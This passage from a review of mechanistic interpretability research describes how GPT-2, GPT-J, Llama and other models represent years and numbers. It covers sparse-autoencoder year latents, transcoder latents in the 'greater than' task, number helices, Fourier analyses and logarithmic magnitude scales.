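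Leask, Bussmann and Nanda call their finding a historical date direction. They note that it matches neither a latent in the dictionary nor a principal component of all the decoder directions, so PCA reveals it only after someone has selected the year latents. The word "direction" is loose, since the dates follow an angle, which needs two dimensions. A single straight axis would order the dates correctly only over a short arc, as the overlap of 1953 and 2001 in the half-circle example shows. The study did not intervene on the model's activations, so there is no evidence that GPT-2 uses the angle to work out dates.

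### Clusters without labels

Selecting the year latents by hand requires knowing what to look for. To find such groups automatically, the researchers applied UMAP to the decoder directions of the second-largest dictionary. UMAP places high-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping neighbours together as far as possible. Most of the single-year latents formed a tight group on the map. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without a preset number of groups, then identified a cluster that corresponded to them.

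PCA on this cluster gave almost the same first two components as PCA on the single-year latents the researchers had picked by hand. They could then project every other latent onto these components and inspect the ones furthest from the mean, as they had done for people and events. Starting from the cluster, researchers do not need to know in advance that the dictionary contains year latents, although a person still has to recognise what the components represent.

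Some other clusters also had components that the researchers could partly interpret, but the vast majority did not, and the method found no cluster for weekdays or months. Engels and colleagues had found both in a GPT-2 dictionary for layer 7 with spectral clustering, so the failure probably comes from the method rather than the model. Weekdays may have too few latents to form a dense group on a map of 49,152 points. The researchers say they had spent very little time refining the approach.

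### Later work by the same researchers

On 24 August 2024, the three researchers published *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* with Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues. The post mentions the timeline among the hints of deeper structure in dictionaries. Their 2025 paper with Leask and colleagues concludes that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible latents, and recommends trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The width of a year band therefore depends on the choice of dictionary, and a latent for the 1950s in one dictionary may correspond to several narrower latents in another.

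The calendar study covers one layer of one small model. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) cites it and Engels and colleagues as evidence that month latents form a circle in several models. Engels and colleagues found a circle of years only in GPT-2, so that claim does not extend to years. Neuronpedia hosts a 768-latent dictionary by Joseph Bloom for the same layer, probably the smallest of the eight dictionaries, so other researchers can inspect its year latents.

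Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. This suggests that training is fairly repeatable, but the threshold is too low to show whether a second dictionary of the same size would have bands with the same edges. On a circle that holds a hundred years, two latents centred 12 years apart have a similarity of 0.73 and would count as a match.

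## 2023 to 2025: Latents for number ranges in GPT-2's "greater than" task

The studies of GPT-2 described so far found latents for years but did not test whether the model uses them. The model has to use a year to continue the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", because wars end after they begin, so the next two digits should be above 11. Three studies have analysed how GPT-2 small does this, the first through its neurons and the other two through transcoders. Both transcoder studies found latents that are active only for a range of start years, and the later one gives the limits of the ranges as numbers.

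### The task and GPT-2's answers

Hanna and colleagues drew start years between 02 and 98 and scored GPT-2 by two measures. If s is the start year and p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the two-digit answer y, the measures are:

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y above s) − (sum of p(y) for all other y)

cutoff sharpness = p(s + 1) − p(s − 1)

The first measure is high if the model puts most of its probability on later years, and the second is high if the probability jumps at the start year itself. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on the first and 6.0% on the second. If it gave all its probability to two-digit answers, 81.7% would mean about 91% on later years and 9% on the rest. Its most likely answer was always valid.

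GPT-2's probabilities for the end year dropped 15 to 20 years after the start year. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model had learned how long wars, dynasties and pilgrimages usually last. For a war that began in 1711, the likely answers therefore run from 12 to somewhere between 26 and 31. Several of the latents found with the 1711 sentence have an edge near 30, around this upper limit.

### The neurons behind the answers

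Much of the computation happens in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer at the final "17" can use the start year only if attention heads first copy it there. To find the components involved, Hanna and colleagues used path patching. They replaced the input to one component at a time with activations from a sentence whose start year ended in 01, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured how much the answers got worse.

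They found that seven attention heads carry the start year to the last token, and that MLP layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0) turn it into a preference for later years. When every other component received the 01 sentence, the probability difference was still 72.7%. When only these heads and layers received the 01 sentence, it fell to −36.6%, so the model favoured the wrong years.

Hanna and colleagues also applied PCA to the input of these MLP layers at the last token, and the start years appeared in order along a curve. But removing the dimensions PCA found made little difference to the answers. When they erased all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output, the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. GPT-2 may therefore solve the task largely without the ordered layout, or it may also store the start year in a form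 that these methods miss.

Giving the 01 sentence to most of layer 10's 3,072 neurons had almost no effect. For the important neurons, Hanna and colleagues drew heatmaps with the start years down the side and the possible answers along the bottom. The colour shows how much the neuron raises or lowers an answer's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The third most important neuron contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the other start years. The fourth raises the logits of later answers whatever the start year. The tenth comes closest to having a band, since it lowers the logits of all answers for roughly the last ten start years.

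None of these neurons can compute "greater than" alone. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, scaled by the neuron's activation, so the start year changes the strength of its contribution but not the pattern of answers. The combined contributions of the ten most important neurons roughly matched the correct table, and those of the top 100 or 200 matched it more closely.

Hanna and colleagues could not settle whether GPT-2 compares the numbers or looks up memorised answers, and they conclude that the mechanism lies between the two. The same components also handle a price range that starts at "$17" plus two digits, which is evidence that GPT-2 has not only memorised facts about wars. However, these components are just as active on "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where GPT-2 wrongly predicts a year later than 1732.

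### Transcoders and ranges of start years

A neuron can take part in many unrelated computations, so its heatmap on one task may be hard to interpret. A transcoder replaces the MLP layer's neurons with a larger set of latents, few of which are active at once. It has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts the layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. A latent's band in a transcoder is therefore the range of values for which the latent contributes to the layer's computation, whereas in an SAE it is the range for which the latent helps describe an activation vector.

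Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, proposed transcoders as a tool for tracing computations from layer to layer. If a latent in one layer has activation f and decoder direction d, its direct contribution to a latent in a later layer with encoder direction w is

f × (d · w)

The first factor depends on the text, while the second depends only on the trained weights and so is the same for every sentence. The three researchers developed the method further in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which covers models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They judged transcoders at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness to the model and ease of interpretation.

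One of their test cases was the greater-than task. In layer 10, whose neurons Hanna and colleagues had studied, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder latents that are active on years in certain ranges. The layer's response to start years can therefore be written as a sum of contributions from latents that respond to ranges, even though few of its most important neurons do. The paper plots the ranges of individual latents but doesn't list them, so their exact edges are uncertain.

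### A cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, repeated the analysis with a newer method and described individual latents in more detail in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. This work is undated, but it builds on Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the cross-layer transcoder. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder receives the input of one MLP layer and helps predict the output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used the transcoder to draw attribution graphs, in which the nodes include input tokens, active latents and possible outputs, and the links show how strongly one node contributes to another.

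Goodfire trained its cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The transcoder has 49,152 latents for each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in all, and 79 are active on average. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59%, which usually means that the model predicts the same next token 59% of the time when the transcoder replaces its MLP layers. The latents therefore describe GPT-2's computation only approximately.

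To choose latents, Goodfire drew the attribution graph for a single sentence, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely answers, it took the 16 latents with the strongest links, up to 160 before removing duplicates. It then ran the model on about 100 versions of the sentence, one for each start year, and recorded each chosen latent's activation at the last token. It picked nine by hand that had clear or interesting patterns.

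This selection limits what the results can show about tiling. A latent enters the graph only if it is active on the sentence about 1711, so every band found this way must contain 11. A latent with a band from 60 to 70 could not have appeared. Goodfire suggests that other start years would reveal many similar latents, each with its own narrow range, but did not test this.

### The logit-attribution formula

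GPT-2 scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation vector with a vector for that token, called the unembedding vector. Following Hanna and colleagues, Goodfire measured how much each latent adds to the score of each answer. A cross-layer latent writes one vector into its own layer and one into each later layer, so Goodfire first adds these vectors together:

attribution(y) = f × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) · u(y)

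Here f is the latent's activation at the last token, d₁ to dₙ are its decoder directions for its own layer and all later ones, and u(y) is the unembedding vector of the answer y. The latent promotes y if the result is positive and suppresses it if the result is negative.

Suppose a latent's summed directions have a dot product of 0.5 with the answer "20" and −0.3 with the answer "60". If the latent's activation is 4 when the start year is 11, it adds 2 to the logit of "20" and subtracts 1.2 from the logit of "60". This difference of 3.2 multiplies the odds of "20" over "60" by about 25. If the activation is 2 when the start year is 8, both changes halve. If it is 0 when the start year is 15, the latent has no effect.

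The start year thus affects only the latent's activation, f. Each row of the latent's heatmap is the same pattern of answers multiplied by the activation for that row's start year, and the rows outside the band are blank.

A latent, like a neuron, therefore cannot compute "greater than" alone. In a perfect table, each start year's row has the same high score for every later year and the same low score for every other year. No row is a weighted sum of the others, so GPT-2 would need about as many latents as there are start years to produce the table exactly, though far fewer to produce a rough version. Latents with broad bands may set the general preference for larger numbers, while narrow ones may sharpen the cutoff near a particular start year.

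The formula covers only a latent's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers. It also ignores the normalisation that GPT-2 applies before scoring. Hanna and colleagues had checked their version for neurons by patching the direct paths, and got the same patterns at a different scale. Goodfire cautions that the technique may not carry over to cross-layer transcoders, whose latents each write several vectors.

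### Latents with a band of start years

The nine latents are active on widely different start years. Goodfire gives the layer only for latent 425104, which is in layer 8. That latent's number is consistent with numbering the latents consecutively across the layers from 0, so the other layers in the table are calculated from that numbering.

| Latent | Layer | Active on start years | Answers it promotes | Position of strongest activation in text |
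|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | 8 | Most or all | Above 12, strongly above 60 | Before larger years in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | 8 | Most or all | Above about 15 | Before the largest number in a sequence, including prices |
| 451291 | 9 | Some, with gaps | Above 39, with pockets near 4 and 12 | Before larger numbers, though not always the largest |
| 461858 | 9 | 6 to 14 | From about 10 to 30 | Before larger numbers between 10 and 30 |
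| 349410 | 7 | 11 only | Around 11 | Before numbers under 30 |
| 402486 | 8 | Under 27 | The same low range | Before numbers under 31 |
| 399423 | 8 | Odd years | Even numbers | Before the second half of a contrasting pair |
| 456115 | 9 | Not stated | Multiples of 5 | Mostly on punctuation near a 5 |
| 475549 | 9 | Mostly years ending in 1 | Numbers ending in 2 | Before a 2 |

Latent 461858 is the clearest case of a band. It is active for the nine start years from 6 to 14, promotes answers from about 10 to 30 and suppresses larger ones. GPT-2 favours roughly the same range of answers when the start year is 11. But the latent promotes and suppresses the same answers at 6 as at 14, so for 14 it also promotes some that are too early, which other latents have to correct. Covering all hundred two-digit years with bands of this width would take at least twelve latents.

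Latent 349410 is active only when the start year is 11. Goodfire remarks that such latents look more like special-case lookups than the neurons studied by Hanna and colleagues. This is some evidence that GPT-2 memorised answers, but such latents could also result from the transcoder's size. The transcoder has 16 times as many latents in each layer as GPT-2 has neurons, so feature splitting could have given the start year 11 its own latent even if the model applies one smooth rule to all start years.

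Latent 402486 is active for start years under 27. It promotes answers in the same low range and suppresses larger ones, which Goodfire describes as an inverse greater-than mechanism. Goodfire ranks it 14th out of 137 latents for influence. When the start year is 11, many of these low answers are correct, such as 15 and 20, so the latent may help keep the answer within a likely duration. When the start year is 25, most of the answers it promotes are wrong.

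At the other extreme, latents 425104 and 407684 are not limited to a narrow band. Goodfire finds it puzzling that the heatmap of 425104 hardly depends on the start year, and that it promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. This follows from the formula, because any latent active on both 11 and 90 must favour the same answers for both. The text examples that activate 425104 most strongly are mostly years, with one later date in Roman numerals. Goodfire takes this date as a sign that the latent responds to the meaning of dates rather than to digits, but one example is weak evidence.

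### Latents for parity, multiples of five and last digits

Three of the latents follow patterns unrelated to ranges. Latent 399423 is active on odd start years, promotes even answers and suppresses odd ones. In ordinary text, it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "cons" in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even as one instance. The idea is appealing, but the evidence is one sweep and a set of top examples, and the latent may instead have two unrelated uses.

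Latent 456115 promotes numbers ending in 0 or 5 and suppresses those ending in 1, 4, 6 or 9. Latent 475549 is active mostly on start years ending in 1 and promotes answers ending in 2. In text, it is active before a 2 in numbered lists, dates and timestamps, so its main role may be counting upwards. Its activation peaks at start years ten years apart, like that of the last-digit latents Bhalla and colleagues found. As with the latents for the turns of decades, the tokenizer does not explain the pattern, because GPT-2 reads "11" and "21" as different tokens.

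### The edge near 31

Three latents have an upper limit close to 30. Latent 461858 promotes answers up to about 30, 349410 precedes numbers under 30 in text, and 402486 precedes numbers under 31. Days of the month may explain this limit, since dates make the numbers from 1 to 31 especially common in text. Goodfire does not propose this inference, and calls 402486 a possible general detector for contexts with small numbers.

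Some details fit the inference. GPT-2 has a single token for each of these numbers, so the tokenizer creates no break at 31. The examples for 349410 include dates. An edge just under 31 rather than just above it is also compatible with the inference, because only seven months have a 31st day and a small set of top examples could easily include no 31sts.

Other details count against a link to days of the month. The examples for 402486 come from academic citations, legal documents and technical specifications, where many small numbers are not days. Its edge on the input side is at 27, which matches no obvious division of the calendar. Goodfire's selection method could also produce a limit near 30 even if the latents had nothing to do with dates. It selected latents that strongly affect the most likely answers to a prompt about a war beginning in 1711, and those answers become sparse between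 26 and 31, so latents that promote small numbers were bound to be prominent.

One could separate these explanations by measuring a latent's activation before each number from 25 to 35, both in dates and in other text. A drop between 31 and 32 only in dates would point to days of the month. If the same drop also appeared in lists and citations, the cutoff might come from dates but apply in other text too. A gradual decline would suggest that small numbers are more common.

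### Sweeps and text examples that disagree

For many latents, the sweep over start years and the strongest examples in text did not match. Latent 349410 was active only for the start year 11 in the sweep, but in text it was active before many numbers under 30, in timestamps, forum posts and technical documents. Conversely, latent 425104 was active in text before the larger dates in a passage, which suggests that it depends on the earlier dates, but its heatmap barely changed with the start year.

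Goodfire says the reason is unclear and offers two speculations. The first is that logit attribution considers each latent in isolation, whereas latents interact in the full model. The second is the caution about cross-layer transcoders mentioned above.

Neither speculation explains latent 349410 well. Its attribution was zero for every start year except 11, so by the formula its activation was zero for those years too. The disagreement is therefore about when the latent is active, not how to calculate its effect on the answers.

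The sentence itself is a likelier cause. The sweep changed two digits in a single sentence about a war, while the text examples came from all kinds of documents. Whether a latent passes its threshold depends on the whole activation vector, not only on the year. In the war sentence, perhaps the latent passes its threshold only when the start year is 11, while in a timestamp other information lets it pass for many numbers. The band "11 only" would then depend on the sentence as well as the latent.

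The two methods also differ in which number they use. The sweep varies a number earlier in the sentence, while Goodfire describes the text examples mostly by the number that comes next. A latent that activates before numbers under 31 may do so after almost any number. For latents that promote an answer, the range of numbers they promote is separate from the range that activates them, so there is no reason to expect the two ranges to have the same limits.

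The averaging that Hanna and colleagues used reduces the influence of any one sentence. Goodfire acknowledges that combining scores from several prompts might remove irrelevant latents and give a cleaner circuit. Testing the same latents on several sentence types, such as prices and times of day, would also show which edges stay the same.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Goodfire notes that its latents resemble those Anthropic had found for two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, and described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). For 36 + 59, some latents respond to the approximate size of the two numbers and lead to a sum of about 92. Others respond to the last digits, 6 and 9, and lead to a sum that ends in 5. The only number ending in 5 that is close to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

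The approximate latents correspond to range-tuned ones such as 461858, and the last-digit latents to ones such as 475549. The comparison is loose because addition needs an exact answer, whereas any later year is acceptable in the greater-than task. GPT-2 could do quite well with range-tuned latents alone, and it is unclear how much its last-digit latents help. Outside researchers cannot rerun the sweeps on Claude's latents to check whether the edges of their ranges move with the wording of the prompt, but they can run this check on GPT-2. Other researchers have found that language models arrange numbers on a helix, and Goodfire proposes comparing GPT-2's latents with it.

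## 2025 and 2026: How models lay out numbers before any dictionary is applied

The helix that Goodfire proposed comparing with GPT-2's latents was found by measuring activations without a dictionary. Such measurements are needed to judge the edges of a band, because latents divide up a curve that already exists in the model, and that curve may not have a break where the band ends. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three open models represent whole numbers.

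### Circles and a line in GPT-J

They worked mainly with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model whose tokenizer has a single token for every integer up to 361. They ran the model on the integers from 0 to 360, recorded the activation vectors after the first layer, and applied a Fourier transform. The transform treats the vectors, in numerical order, as a sum of waves and measures the strength of each. A strong wave with a period of 10 means that the vectors for 7, 17 and 27 share a component. GPT-J's vectors had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to a number's parity and last digit.

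The result for period 2 vanished when Kantamneni and Tegmark included one more integer, probably because a Fourier transform of 361 values cleanly separates only waves that complete a whole number of cycles in 361 steps. Waves of period 5 and 10 complete 72.2 and 36.1 cycles, which are close enough to whole numbers, but a wave of period 2 completes 180.5, so its strength leaks into neighbouring frequencies. By the same reasoning, 360 values cannot isolate a period of 100, which completes 3.6 cycles. Kantamneni and Tegmark were cautious about such long waves but still included a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people count in base 10.

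The activations also had a part that did not repeat. For the integers from 0 to 99, the first principal component rose in a nearly straight line. Over the whole range it jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit integers in a different space. The number of tokens can't explain the jump, since 99 and 100 are both single tokens. A latent whose range ends at 99 could therefore reflect a real break in the activations.

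For the integers up to 99, Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the line and the circles in one formula:

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the activation vector for the number a, and the matrix C turns the nine coordinates in the brackets into its 4,096 entries. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle. A line and one circle make an ordinary helix. The formula has four circles that share one line, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalized helix. To find C, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, fitted the nine coordinates to them by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full vector.

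### The coordinates of 27 and 37

Comparing a few numbers shows how the formula places them.

| Part of the helix | 27 | 37 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 27 | 37 | 28 |
| Circle of period 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Circle of period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| Circle of period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| Circle of period 100 | (−0.13, 0.99) | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.19, 0.98) |

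27 and 37 agree in six of the nine coordinates and differ only on the line and the circle with the longest period. (Integers occupy only two points on the circle of period 2, because its sine is zero for every integer.) With circles of equal size and no line, 27 would lie 0.62 from 37 but 2.40 from its neighbour 28. In GPT-J, the circles with longer periods are larger, which brings neighbouring numbers closer together. Even so, the distances between the activations of different numbers rise and fall with a clear period of 10.

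Both kinds of latent found in GPT-2 would fit such a structure. An encoder direction in the plane of the largest circle would give a latent active on a band of consecutive numbers. A direction in the plane of the period-10 circle would give a latent active on 7, 17, 27 and so on, much like the Goodfire latent that responds mostly to start years ending in 1.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this layout too. When it answered an addition problem wrongly, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Those answers sit at the same point as the correct one on every small circle.

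### Tests of whether the model uses the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave GPT-J an addition problem, replaced the first number's activation vector with that of a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new correct sum rose. At the most effective layer, inserting the whole vector raised the logit by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-coordinate helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. Removing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

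Subtracting 23 gave a similar result, but the nine principal components outperformed the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. On multiplication, the components scored 6.65 and the helix scored 5.16. The activations therefore contain some information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested whether the positions between fitted numbers have meaning. They fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to all the numbers except those ending in 3, then projected 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. The held-out numbers landed roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is good evidence for a continuous curve rather than a hundred separate points that happen to fit a formula. A fit to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data.

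A line puts numbers in order but places neighbors such as 27 and 28 too close together for accurate addition, while the small circles put them far apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's activations with an R² of 0.997 and did addition by adding positions on it. For sums below 100, this gave the correct answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

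Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B also have helices for the numbers being added, though the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama. In May 2026, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to a group of neurons in layer 18 that add separately on each circle. Goodfire takes the four circles largely from earlier work, but it plots Llama's own activations for periods 2, 5 and 10. The paper's new result is that the same neurons handle months. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 8 and 6 and converts 14 into February. Moving the activations along the circles changed the month Llama gave, but only after Goodfire enlarged the circles to many times their natural size. Goodfire calls its account incomplete for that reason.

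### The same periods in other models

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Input embeddings are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The distances between numbers followed a more similar pattern across models than the distances between random word pieces. All eight models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, so the exact figure matters less than the much weaker agreement for word pieces.

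They then trained a probe, a small classifier that recovers a value from an activation vector. It represents each number as a set of waves and learns each wave's frequency, height and shift. They tested it in six models on numbers that were not in its training data, in ordinary text about time, arithmetic, medicine and cooking. Accuracy was above 90% in most cases, and most of the poor results came from the first and last layers.

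Two of their findings affect how to measure a band. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on ordinary text also worked on templated arithmetic, but a probe trained on the templates failed on ordinary text. A band measured by varying the number in a single sentence may likewise not hold in ordinary text. When a number took several tokens, a probe on the last token's activation recovered the preceding three-digit token with 99% accuracy, though accuracy fell quickly for tokens further back. A Llama model therefore probably still represents the "194" in 1945 when it reaches the "5".

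### Fourier peaks without usable information

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including word embeddings that are much simpler than language models. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, because writers use round numbers more often than others. Models may therefore show the same peaks merely because their embeddings reflect how common each number is, rather than because they share an understanding of numbers.

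A stricter test is whether a linear probe can determine the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. Fu and colleagues scored this with Cohen's κ:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

T is the divisor, and 1/T is the accuracy of guessing. Several models of about 300 million parameters were trained on the same ten billion tokens. For T = 10, a transformer, the architecture of all the language models discussed so far, had a κ of 85%. An LSTM, an older architecture that processes text with a running memory, had a κ near zero, although its Fourier peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

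Fu and colleagues prove that a Fourier peak is necessary for such a probe to work but not sufficient. Their proof builds an embedding from a number's remainder r and the number of whole blocks m before it, so that 27 has r = 7 and m = 2:

e(n) = A·r + B·m

Suppose A is 1 and the numbers run from 0 to 99. If B is 0.01, then 27 and 37 lie at 7.02 and 7.03, far from any number with a different last digit, so a probe can tell the ten last digits apart. If B is 1, then 27, 36 and 45 all lie at 9, so a probe cannot tell their last digits apart. The Fourier peak at period 10 is the same size in both cases, because it depends only on the average position for each last digit, and these averages stay one unit apart.

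When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers, the peaks remained but the probe performed at chance. When they instead swapped the sequences of numbers between texts, κ for T = 10 fell from 85% to 29%. The model therefore learns last digits largely from the words near each number, and partly from other nearby numbers.

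Tokenization affects how models trained only on addition represent numbers. With sums of up to nine digits, which span several three-digit tokens, the models learned remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. With sums that fit in one token, the representation varied with the training algorithm and the random seed.

Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened on the helix in GPT-J, so the evidence for it is stronger than a Fourier spectrum alone would provide. But a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, in an embedding or a latent's tuning curve, may come from how often round numbers appear in text.

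### Logarithmic or linear size

The small circles represent a number's remainders. Researchers disagreed about a separate feature, the overall spacing from small to large numbers. On a linear scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 110, while on a logarithmic scale it is as far as 100 is from 200. Equal stretches of a logarithmic curve therefore cover wider ranges as the numbers grow. AlQuabeh and colleagues applied PCA to activations in 2025 and found logarithmic spacing. In the same year, Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes and concluded that the encoding was linear.

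Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, set out to reconcile them. He placed 26 values from 1 to 1,000 in five short sentences, ran Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on them, and averaged the activations for each value over the sentences. He then measured the distance between every pair of values in layers 16 to 31 and compared three rules for predicting it:

linear: d = a + b · |n₁ − n₂|

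logarithmic: d = a + b · |log n₁ − log n₂|

power: d = a + b · |n₁^β − n₂^β|

In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic rule explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, and the linear rule explained 14 to 32%. The linear rule did not fit best in any layer of either model. The power rule's fitted exponent β was about 0.01, where 1 would be linear and values near 0 are practically logarithmic. Cacioli concludes that both earlier groups were right about different things, because the distances are logarithmic overall, but the curve is smooth and always rises, so a linear probe can still recover the values.

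The number of digits grows with the logarithm of a number, so a response to digit count could look like a logarithmic scale. Cacioli estimated the two effects separately and found that log-magnitude explained 55 to 63% of the variance, while digit count explained 8 to 15%. The boundaries between one, two and three digits were still clear in most layers, which agrees with the jump at 100 in GPT-J. A sweep across 99 and 100 therefore crosses a real but secondary break.

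The choice of values limits what the study can show about the helix. Of the 17 values from 10 upwards, every one except the number 15 ends in 0, so almost all of them sit at the same point on each of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The test therefore had little chance of detecting those circles, and its result is not evidence against them. Cacioli notes that logarithmic distances don't determine the form of the representation, and that any smooth compression of size would give similar results.

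GPT-J's first principal component for the numbers 0 to 99 is nearly linear, which seems to conflict with a logarithmic scale, where 1 to 10 would take up as much room as 10 to 100. The choice of layer may explain this, since Kantamneni and Tegmark used the first layer's output and Cacioli found the logarithmic pattern weaker in early layers.

He also found that early layers had more effect on the models' answers. He shifted activations along the direction that tracks log-magnitude while Llama compared two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, this changed the probability of the answer by only 2.8 percentage points, but that was about four times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had barely more effect than random shifts. The model therefore does not necessarily rely on the pattern most in the layer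 where it is clearest.

The logarithmic scale may come from how often numbers appear in text. Cacioli counted six million integers in OpenWebText, the collection on which Leask and colleagues had trained their GPT-2 dictionaries, and found that the frequency of a number n is proportional to n^−0.77, so a number ten times as large is about six times as rare. A system that gives more room to common values would spread out small numbers and squeeze large ones together. Cacioli did not vary the distribution, so the evidence is only a correlation.

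Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from activations in several models of seven to eight billion parameters. In Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. Across models, the probes could not identify the larger of two numbers within about 15% of each other.

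An estimate of size with an error of 2.3% is far too coarse for years. At 1945 that error is 45 years, and the whole twentieth century spans only about 5%. A latent that responds only to the years from 1940 to 1955 must therefore depend on something more precise, such as circles or a separate curve for years.

### The curve of the twentieth century

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) measured such a curve in GPT-2 in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They took the vectors for twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues had found in layer 7 and scaled each to length one. These vectors are rebuilt from a cluster of latents, so the measurement is less direct than those of the number helix.

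In three dimensions, the years lie on a single bending curve, whereas the earlier two-dimensional plot had shown a circle. Modell and colleagues linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the distance from 1900 to every other year along the links. These distances put the years in almost exact calendar order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. If the curve had closed into a circle, 1999 would have been near 1900 and the correlation would have been much lower. The result supports an open curve, though the researchers often had to remove false links by hand when they used this method. Researchers have since reported that years form a helix in Llama 3.1 8B.

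Modell and colleagues also tested the spacing. They assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on how far apart the values are:

cosine similarity = g(distance²)

For vectors of length one, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For nearby values, this is approximately −2g′(0) times the squared distance between the values, where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

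length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length along the quantity

Recent years were further apart along the curve than early ones, so distance along it was not proportional to calendar time. Modell and colleagues replaced the year with log(2019 − year), because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. Lengths along the curve matched this scale with a correlation of 0.99. Reference years up to a decade earlier give nearly the same scale, so the fit does not show that 2019 itself is special.

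On this scale, the ten years from 1989 to 1999 take up 4.6 times as much of the curve as the ten from 1900 to 1910. The 29 years after 1970 take up half of the curve. If the curve were divided into ten bands of equal length, the earliest would span about 19 years and the latest about four.

GPT-2 seems to arrange these years by their distance from the present. The logarithmic scale for ordinary numbers does not explain the stretching, because on that scale 1989 to 1999 would be slightly shorter than 1900 to 1910. Modell and colleagues do not test why the recent years are stretched, but the model may have more to distinguish about them.

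The curve is some evidence that the year latents in the calendar study by Leask, Bussmann and Nanda have broader bands for older years because GPT-2 places those years closer together, but the dictionary could also have produced the curve. A dictionary with only a few broad latents for early years would rebuild those years as nearly identical vectors, even if GPT-2 kept them apart. Repeating the test on GPT-2's raw activations, averaged over many sentences, would show whether the closeness comes from the model or the dictionary.

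Modell and colleagues embedded the dates from "1st January" to "31st December" with OpenAI's text-embedding-large-3, which represents a whole text as one vector, and found that the dates form a loop. Distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted the short way round the year. This held only after they reduced the embeddings to the first few principal components. The components they dropped often had clear structure too, so the loop is probably only part of how the model represents a date.

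## 2026: How latents divide the years in Llama 3.1 8B

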